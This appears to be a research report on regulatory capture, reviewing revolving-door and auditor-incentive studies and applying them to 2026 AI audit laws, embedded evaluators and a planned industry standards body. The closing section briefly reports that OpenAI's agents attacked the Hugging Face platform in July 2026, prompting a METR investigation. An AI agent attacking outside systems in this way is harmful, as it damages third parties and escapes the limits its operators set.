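*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), a study of the US patent office, provides the strongest evidence of leniency. Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent covers. Many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors, so in this study the law firm stands in for the regulated company. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly registered patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000.

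The setting is unusually good for research. The office assigns applications within each technical unit roughly at random, so examiners can't pick easy ones from a firm they like. The filing firm's name is prominent on the correspondence, and the firm knows which examiner made the decision. A supervisor must approve a junior examiner's work, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this approval mostly a "rubber stamp".

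The study covers just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015, 63% of which led to a patent. Its most demanding test compares an examiner's decisions on a future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on other firms' applications, adjusting for each firm's usual success rate. For example, if an examiner normally grants 65% of applications, and one firm's applications normally succeed 3 percentage points more often than average, one would expect the examiner to grant 68% of that firm's applications. If the firm later hired the examiner, the study's estimate implies a rate of about 76.5%, or 8.5 points more. With fewer controls, the estimated gap is 11.9 points.

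An examiner might simply have liked the firm's work, and joined it for that reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for leniency in places where a wish for a job would produce it:

- Other possible employers. Examiners who left granted 5.0 points more patents to firms in the same postal code as the firm that hired them, and 2.3 points more to firms elsewhere in that city, even though none of these firms hired them.
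- Hiring conditions. The gap in favour of the future employer averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.
- Home ties. Examiners often took jobs near their old college. Those who left the office were more generous to firms near that college, while a comparison with other examiners showed no such pattern.

The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also seem to have been weaker. An examiner normally makes an applicant narrow the claims, which adds about 65 words to the shortest independent claim. When the firm later hired the examiner, this narrowing added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words. Later patents cited these patents 21% to 27% less often, and citations are a common though rough measure of quality.

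Some of these results are less secure than they look. Tabakovic and Wollmann's main estimate seems to rest on about 170 decisions out of a million, since their sample shrinks by that many when they exclude applications from an examiner's future employer. The estimate amounts to 14 to 20 extra patents. The comparison between good and bad years for hiring is fragile because there are only roughly a dozen of these decisions a year. The tests on neighbouring firms use far more applications and are more convincing.

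The drop in citations is also too large for leniency alone to explain. Suppose an examiner grants 75 of a firm's 100 applications instead of the usual 63. Even if nobody cited the 12 extra patents, average citations would fall by only 16%. Either the true drop is smaller, which the wide margin of error allows, or the applications differed in some other way. The test on colleges has a problem too. The published sample size for examiners who left is 952,162 applications, but these examiners handled only about 7% of the million applications in the main sample. The number fits the examiners who stayed much better.

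Despite these problems, several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and comparing decisions within each examiner's own record rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that the pattern doesn't require any agreement between examiner and firm. An examiner who is about to ask a firm for a job may just avoid annoying it.

### Credit analysts

Credit rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Their analysts often move to the banks and companies whose debt they graded. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compares the ratings that departing analysts gave with those of other agencies. If two agencies give a company the same grade, but only one raises it shortly before its analyst joins the company, the difference suggests that the analyst inflated the grade.

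Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved, but showed no sign of inflating other companies' ratings. Judging by market measures of credit quality, the inflated ratings also appeared to have become less informative. The effect was small, roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings by Tabakovic and Wollmann's estimate.

*The job rating game* (Kempf, 2020) gives more favourable evidence about the same kind of move. Kempf linked the careers of 245 analysts at Moody's, one of the largest credit rating agencies, to 24,406 ratings of securities backed by loans and other assets, issued between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves.

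Kempf measured accuracy by how far Moody's later corrected an analyst's initial rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts couldn't hide their errors. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time were 78% (5.5 percentage points) more likely to join such a bank. The result also held when she measured accuracy by investors' losses.

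Banks may have hired analysts who were already good. To test whether the prospect of a job also made analysts work harder, Kempf compared each analyst's accuracy when the chance of being hired was higher and when it was lower. One method used sudden changes in demand for investment bankers. The other used departures among analysts who had started in the same year but rated different products, since a colleague's move can signal that jobs are available without changing the difficulty of the analyst's own work. Both methods implied that accuracy improved by about 40% when the chance of an investment banking job rose by one standard deviation.

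She also found signs of favouritism. Optimistic ratings in general did not improve an analyst's job prospects, but analysts who were optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to get a job there. In Kempf's earlier draft, analysts who moved to investment banks were more accurate than their colleagues, except on securities from their future employers. ProMarket, a website on economics and business, reports that their ratings of these securities became less accurate in their last year at Moody's.

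Former analysts could also help their new employers obtain better ratings after the move. *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities* used LinkedIn profiles to count former rating analysts at companies that issued asset-backed securities. It found that the more of them a company employed, the more likely its new securities were to have inflated ratings. Analysts may have done favours for their future employers before leaving the agency, but they may also know how to design a security that barely passes the agency's tests, and a ban on favours would not stop them from using that knowledge.

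### Government lawyers and bank regulators

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the law on financial markets, and its lawyers often move to private firms that defend companies against it. In *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. When data collection ended, 58% still worked at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere.

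The study measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally. It did not use wins and losses, because 93% of cases settled, and a settlement may reflect either weakness or strength.

SEC lawyers who later joined private firms obtained higher damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but did not differ from them in how often their cases led to criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The differences were clearest among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm that does this more than three quarters of other firms do, rather than a typical firm, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against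 the chief executive. These firms seem to have hired either strict lawyers or lawyers who had been strict in order to attract such an offer.

But on some of the three measures, enforcement was weaker when a lawyer who later joined a specialist firm had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when that firm had many former SEC staff. In both situations, a lawyer's contacts may matter more than courtroom skill.

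The study's most serious gap is that it covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. Suppose two lawyers each investigate ten companies, five with serious violations worth $20 million each and five with minor ones worth $4 million each. One lawyer charges all ten and collects an average of $12 million per case. The other drops the five minor cases as a favour and collects an average of $20 million, so the more lenient lawyer looks much tougher in the data. deHaan and colleagues tested for this problem only indirectly, by checking whether results differed for cases with heavy media coverage, which are harder to drop. They found no difference.

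Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised the same concern in The New York Times. His organisation had found that current and former SEC employees were in contact long before investigations reached litigation. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) consider the research inconclusive on whether departures of enforcement staff have weakened the agency.

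*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online career histories of people who had worked for US banking regulators. It compares their job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators left for the private sector in strict periods, the opposite of what would be expected if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The paper also cites a finding by Agarwal and others that state regulators who gave banks harsher ratings moved to the private sector more often.

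This counts against a simple exchange of leniency for jobs, but it doesn't show that the strict regulators were the ones who left. When enforcement increases, banks may hire anybody who understands the rules, including lenient officials. Lucca and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule out distortions in individual decisions. They also describe a different danger, "regulatory schooling", in which regulators have a reason to favour complicated rules if knowledge of them is worth more to a future employer. Staff at an AI testing institute could have a similar incentive to prefer elaborate procedures that only former staff can explain to companies.

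### Why the studies reach different results

The studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest, because they often address different questions. Some test whether officials who leave are lenient in general, while others test whether they are lenient toward the employer they later join.

| People studied | All their decisions | Decisions about the future employer |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | About 4.5 points more grants, and patents with 6% to 9% more citations | A further 8.5 to 11.9 points, and fewer citations |
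| Credit analysts at several agencies (Cornaggia and colleagues) | No inflation for other companies | Inflated ratings before the move |
| Analysts at Moody's (Kempf) | More accurate than colleagues | No more accurate, and worse in the last year |
| SEC lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | As tough as colleagues, or tougher | The employer was a law firm, not the company charged |
| Bank regulators (Lucca and colleagues) | More departures when enforcement was strict | Not measured |

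Most of the table could be explained if officials who leave for industry tend to do their jobs well, partly because they want to be hired, but favour companies that might hire them. An average across all their decisions would hide this favouritism if it affected only a few of them. Only about one in 400 applications handled by patent examiners who later left came from the examiner's future employer. An AI tester whose institute deals with five companies might spend a fifth of their time on a future employer's models, so the same degree of favouritism would affect a much larger share of their decisions.

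It also matters whether a regulator's strictness hurts the firms that might later hire them. An SEC lawyer who wins large damages from an accounting fraudster does not hurt most law firms, and may bring them business by showing how dangerous the SEC can be. But a patent examiner who rejects an application directly harms the firm that filed it. AI testers are in a similar position to the examiner, because a bad result delays or embarrasses the company that might employ them.

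The third condition is whether anyone can see the quality of a decision. Moody's corrected its analysts' mistakes, and investors eventually lost money on bad ratings, so banks could tell a careful analyst from a careless one. A vulnerability that a tester finds in a model is similarly visible, but a danger the tester overlooks may never be discovered, or may be discovered only after the tester has changed jobs. When quality is visible, skilled people are rewarded, but they may still do a future employer a small favour. Analysts at Moody's worked under close scrutiny and still seem to have rated their future employers' deals less accurately.

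People may favour a future employer or industry mainly when a move is close. Kempf's analysts did worse on future employers' securities just before they left, and Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Cohen in which members of the US communications regulator who later joined the industry voted more in its favour in their final year. If timing matters in this way, an official with a job interview next month is a greater risk than one who plans to leave in five years.

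CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly concludes from the literature that whether the revolving door looks desirable can change with the agency. A single figure for its effect would therefore mean little for an AI institute. The closest comparison is an examiner or analyst who judges a few named employers. The evidence of favouritism in these roles is reasonably strong, though the measured effects are modest.

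### What former officials sell

Former officials may also be useful to companies because of the people they know. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measured the value of such contacts by tracking what happened to the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a member of the US Congress when that member left office. At that point the lobbyist loses a contact in power but has the same experience and knowledge of Congress as before.

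Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when the senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and revenue had not been declining beforehand. The 2011 version of their paper compares these lobbyists with others whose former employers were in the same party and chamber but stayed in office, so a general loss of influence by one party can't explain the result. Lobbyists connected to members of the committees responsible for taxes and spending lost a substantial amount, while those connected to other members had no statistically detectable loss.

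The drop amounts to about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist, but this is not lost salary, because the study counts the full value of each contract for every lobbyist who works on it. The remaining 76% does not reflect expertise alone, since former staff know many people in Congress besides their old employer. The study shows that connections have a large value of their own, but not how much of a lobbyist's income comes from skill.

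A former AI official could likewise bring a company knowledge of how an institute tests models and friendly access to its staff. The knowledge is useful until the tests change, but the access is useful only while those colleagues remain, so an official hired mainly for access would become less valuable when the institute's leadership changed. Reviewing the official's old decisions would also miss any favours gained through this access, since they come from the staff who stayed at the institute.

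### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off rules are meant to prevent both leniency in office and the later use of contacts, but they vary widely in what they forbid. Sheila Bair, a former head of the US bank deposit insurer, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. The rule for senior SEC officials was much milder. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* reports that Robert Khuzami, who headed the SEC's enforcement division before joining the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, could not appear before the SEC on behalf of the firm's clients for one year, but could still advise colleagues and clients behind the scenes.

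Such a rule limits the use of personal access for a while. It does little to prevent leniency before the official leaves, because it makes the job offer only slightly less attractive. The access may also outlast the restriction, since the evidence on lobbyists suggests that a contact stays valuable for as long as that contact remains in power. A longer ban on any employment in the industry would be more effective, but it would also deter more recruits.

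Suppose, using the patent office figures, that an examiner stays three years at a salary of $104,000 and wants to move to a job that pays $160,000. If the rules require a one-year wait and the examiner can find no other work, the lost $160,000 comes to about $53,000 for each year of public service, or about half the salary. A candidate who knows this in advance may never apply. An office could pay departing staff during the wait, but it would get no work from them that year.

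Evidence on recruitment is mostly indirect. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of people who began working for banking regulators in 1988 stayed for three years or more, compared with 64% of those who began two decades later. People with more education left sooner. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that limits on mobility may make it even harder to attract and keep talented staff. But regulators were already losing people without strict limits, and the figures don't measure how many candidates a limit would deter.

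Reforms of stock research provide a rough parallel from the private sector. A Cato Institute article reports that 31.1% of star analysts who left investment banks' research departments after the reforms moved to investment funds, up from 24.1% before. Highly paid specialists may respond to new restrictions by moving to jobs the restrictions do not cover. However, these analysts already worked in finance, so the figures are weak evidence of how people decide whether to enter public service.

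Limits also weaken the incentive to do good work. Kempf argues that a broad ban on jobs in the industry would reduce analysts' effort more than a narrow one covering only moves to companies they have recently rated. The narrow ban also targets the decisions where favouritism appeared. Tabakovic and Wollmann found evidence of leniency but decline to recommend restrictions, because examiners who leave may work harder in the hope of leaving, and the researchers can't weigh that benefit against the harm with their data.

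A ban on joining only the companies a person has overseen would work less well for frontier AI than for banking. An analyst barred from three banks can still join dozens of others, but a tester who has examined models from every frontier company would be barred from all of them. An institute could keep the ban narrow by assigning each tester to only one or two companies, but the testers would then see fewer models, learn less, and spend more time with the same company's staff.

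It might be better to focus on the period when a move is likely. An institute could require staff to report job talks with a company as soon as they begin, take them off that company's models at once, and have a colleague recheck their recent work on it. This rule would leave most careers open. But it would depend on honest reporting, and it would miss testers who are generous to a company long before they apply, as the patent examiners were to firms that never hired them.

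### Movement between AI companies and their testers

People have moved in both directions between frontier AI companies and the bodies that examine their models. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before she became the institute's chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who had led language model alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025) in 2024. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded the independent evaluator METR. In the opposite direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

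These are prominent examples, not a sample, so they can't show how common such moves are. They do show that testing bodies have given senior technical posts to people with experience inside the companies, as one would expect when few others have the skills. None of the career studies above covers AI testers, and a change of employer is not in itself evidence of a biased decision.

Four of these five people moved from a company to an oversight body, while most of the research concerns moves the other way. DeHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in case outcomes when the SEC lawyer had previously worked at a private law firm, but their sample was small (195 lawyer-case combinations). Former law firm employees also have no obvious stake in the companies the SEC charges, whereas a former employee of an AI company may still own shares in it.

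Shares could matter more than a past salary because they tie the holder to one company throughout their time in office, and their value depends on the success of the models under review. Selling them removes the financial interest, but not friendships or a shared outlook. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell, and a holder who couldn't sell them would have to withdraw from decisions about that company and probably about its closest competitors. Someone who had worked at two of the leading companies could end up withdrawing from much of the institute's work.

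Most of the conditions that favoured leniency in other fields also apply to testers who might leave an institute for an AI company. There are few possible employers, testers know which one they are dealing with, and a strict finding directly affects the company that might hire them. If the result for patent examiners also holds here, the risk is greatest when AI companies are hiring quickly. The main incentive against leniency is the wish to display skill, as in Che's model, but it has little effect on less visible choices, such as how long to continue testing after finding nothing or how strongly to word a warning.

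## Tests of who chooses and pays the inspector

An inspector who has never worked for a company and doesn't hope to may still depend on it for future fees. In many industries, the company being inspected chooses the inspector, pays them and decides whether to hire them again. Most of the AI audit arrangements that lawmakers and companies proposed or adopted in 2026 leave at least some of these powers with the company. No audit under the new state laws is due before 2028, so the best evidence on how these arrangements work comes from factories, bond ratings and banks.

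### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

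Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system's formal safeguards looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

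The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
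- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors in advance.

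Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while 59% did in repeat measurements. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were fabricating data. Real readings could also cluster just under the limit if plants cleaned up only as far as the law required, or if regulatory capture had led the regulator to set the limit where plants could just meet it, but the repeat measurements should then have shown the same cluster.

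The table covers all pollutants, with percentages worked out from the study's regression estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

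Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. But the share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because most of the reduction came from plants so dirty that they remained above it. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations, so these plants risked the most if auditors reported their pollution accurately.

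The result on pollution is less secure than the result on reporting because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, which is at the edge of statistical significance. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

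Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if it came from a plant under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. A stricter comparison, which also used the repeat measurements, found a difference in the same direction but was too imprecise to rule out chance. Most research on capture is about what kind of person serves on a body, but the Gujarat study suggests that changing the terms of service can change what the same people report.

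### Why the four changes are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the randomized comparison shows only their combined effect. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small to give clear results.

They also expected the changes to depend on one another. If the fee rose but nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, repeat measurements would have less effect, because a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. A study of any one change could therefore find no effect, even if the package needed that change to work.

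The timing of changes in reported pollution offers some evidence about the effect of accuracy pay. During the first year, reported pollution at plants under the new system gradually fell, presumably because the plants were becoming cleaner. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to this trend, with no such jump at the other plants. But at the start of that year the researchers also reassigned auditors and showed them how their accuracy would be scored, and either change could have contributed to the jump.

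There is also tentative evidence that repeat measurements improved reporting. Audit firms that had recently had a client rechecked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, but not at plants under the new one. They may have realised that the old-system plants could be checked too. Higher income alone probably does not explain the overall results, because a firm that worked under both systems had the same income when it wrote both kinds of report.

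Random rechecks are a stronger deterrent for auditors with many clients. If a regulator rechecks a fifth of all audits, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. An auditor whose only client is one AI company has a 20% chance in any year, and a 67% chance over five years of filing false reports. A programme for frontier AI would therefore need to recheck most of its audits, which should be affordable because there would be few of them.

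### Bond ratings and bank examinations

A change at the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. The agency originally sold its ratings to investors, but in 1974 it began to charge the companies whose bonds it rated, as its rival Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the change. While investors paid Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower on average than those from Moody's. After the change, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

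The comparison with Moody's rules out the explanation that bonds had become safer, because both agencies would have noticed. Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greatest. A general change in its methods, made at about the same time for some other reason, would not obviously produce this pattern. The study does not establish whether the ratings became less accurate, since Standard & Poor's may have been too strict before. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The difference in ratings was larger when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

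Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a schedule fixed by law, so a bank has no say over who carries out its next inspection. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings the two gave the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed these downgrades when their turn came. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often.

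State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, and a lack of resources explained some of the gap. The hope of a job in banking doesn't seem to have been the cause, since Agarwal and colleagues found no support for it. An official who spares a weak bank to protect local borrowers may be making a mistake, but this is capture only if banks brought it about. The study shows that two public bodies can apply the same rule very differently even when neither depends on the bank for its next assignment.

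Regulators could use the same method to detect leniency among AI evaluators. If two institutes took turns examining a company's releases, a persistent gap between their findings would suggest that one was more lenient. However, AI models can change much more between releases than banks do between examinations, so it would be better for both institutes to test the same model at the same time. Even then, a gap wouldn't show which institute was right. Researchers could check bank ratings against later bank failures, but serious AI incidents are rarer and may result from decisions the company made after the test.

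### Bias that payment rules do not remove

A ban on fees that depend on the result can stop a company from buying a particular finding, but it does less to prevent bias that auditors do not notice. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested how a connection to an interested party affects judgement. Participants favoured the side they were connected to in both their public statements and their private judgements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Because their private judgements were also biased, they seem to have believed their assessments rather than knowingly misreported their views.

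Short experiments can't show how strong this effect would be in an audit relationship that lasts for years. The Gujarat study does show that better incentives can remove much of an auditor's bias. But those auditors were inventing numbers, which is hard to do unintentionally. An AI auditor who must decide whether a safeguard is "adequate" can much more easily reach a biased judgment in good faith, so the same incentives might achieve less.

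Disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy when the conflict remains, can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar more closely suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more if the person's estimate was accurate, others if it was high. Only some of the people whose advisers gained from high estimates learned about this incentive.

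| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made people more sceptical. They estimated about $6 below the advice when they knew of the conflict, compared with about $3 when they did not. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, which more than offset the extra scepticism. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount the advice, or felt that a warning had made exaggeration fair.

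In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the receiver knows exactly how far to discount the advice. Officials who read an auditor's reports every year might come closer to knowing this than strangers in a laboratory, and an auditor with a reputation to protect has more reason to be careful. Disclosure is still useful when it leads a conflicted person to withdraw, but it protects less when the person stays and readers must guess how much to discount.

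### AI audit arrangements in 2026

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but audits become mandatory a year later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor's report must name the staff involved, describe any conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

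The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain them as far as these concerns allow. The state receives the redacted copy.

The audit checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. Because the developer writes that framework, an honest auditor could find full compliance with one that permits too much risk.

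California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Companies do not have to hire these organisations. The organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for withdrawing a designation, for instance because of a conflict of interest.

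An earlier draft would have made their approval much more valuable. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a version in which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier. In the enacted law, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant to an injured person's lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

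The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. According to the legislature's summary, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove an auditor from the registry. Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final summary includes neither limit. Under the rules it describes, auditors are barred from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore be lenient in the hope of a job and apply for it the day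 after the audit ends.

At the federal level there is only a voluntary one-page accord, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the National Law Review, it calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. The accord doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or require anyone to publish the results. It has no legal force, although it suggests that governments might later turn these steps into law.

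In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator can see more than one who visits for a week, but will also form closer relationships with the company's staff, which Kwak describes as one of the channels of cultural capture.

The last arrangement is a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokers fund to regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes reports that the new body would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. The table compares these plans and laws with the two systems in Gujarat.

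| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Plant; regulator can strike off | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, by lot | Central fund | Not the plant | Engineering colleges, 20% of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer, by hiring another next year | No recheck in the audit rules |
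| California SB 813 | Company, if it wants an assessment | Company, at market rates | Company; state can withdraw designation | No routine recheck |
| California AB 1405 | Company, from registered auditors | Left to company and auditor | Company; state can remove from registry | State can investigate alleged violations |
| White House accord | Company | Not specified | Not specified | Board committee oversees reports |
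| Embedded evaluators | No legal rule; company decides whom to admit | No legal rule | No legal rule; company controls access | No legal rule |
| Planned standards body | Body would certify auditors; choice among them not settled | Not settled; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money | Not settled | Not settled |

The Illinois system resembles the old one in Gujarat more than the new one. It bans fees that depend on the findings but leaves a larger incentive in place, the hope of being rehired. If an auditor makes a profit of $300,000 on each yearly audit, and a harsh report would cut its chance of next year's contract from 90% to 60%, that report costs it an expected $90,000, even though this year's fee is fixed. The expected loss is greater if the contract might otherwise continue for several years. To remove this incentive, the ban on financial interests would also have to cover the hope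 of repeat business, and no auditor whom the developer can rehire could meet such a rule.

AI auditors won't necessarily falsify a quarter of their findings. In Gujarat the regulator barely looked at the reports, and auditors competed to offer the lowest price. An AI audit will carry a named auditor's signature, and journalists and rival companies will probably read it closely. A serious mistake could ruin a firm that has few clients and depends on its reputation. But outsiders can find mistakes only in the parts the developer publishes.

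The Illinois law could also make audits difficult to recheck. For security reasons, a developer may restrict how auditors take notes or copy documents, and may require them to work on its premises. The developer must keep the complete report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but a second auditor might lack the notes needed to see how the first reached a conclusion.

Rechecking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy also require a correct answer to compare with. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment. A second AI auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests that its framework requires, but checking whether the developer correctly judged a model to be safe is much harder. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in a Council on Foreign Relations article that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a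 model can change after its certification. Paying auditors to agree with a second team might then reward them for using the same flawed method.

Random assignment doesn't require as many firms as Gujarat's 34 to 42 auditors. If only three qualified firms are free of conflicts, drawing one at random still prevents the company from choosing the most lenient. A firm that expects its next assignment to come from the lottery also has less reason to please the company. This matters for California, which still needs to strengthen its supply of AI evaluators, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. Two of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

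The two states have each adopted part of such a system. Illinois requires audits but keeps no list of approved auditors, while California will have a list but does not require companies to use it. A state that required audits and kept a list could collect a fixed fee from each developer, assign an auditor from the list and pay a second firm to recheck the work, all without any new source of public money.

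### Who should fund a standards body

Hassabis, whose July 2026 proposal the three companies took up, wrote that the body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his reasons, which are to attract world-class technical staff and pay for computing power.

The cost of computing is an obstacle for outside evaluators. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated the incident. It used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free, according to an article on the website of the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813. METR would otherwise have needed to find this money for a single investigation. However, the arrangement meant that OpenAI supplied a resource METR needed to investigate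 OpenAI's own conduct, and the model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An evaluator that relies on such gifts has a reason to avoid losing them, though the gift doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

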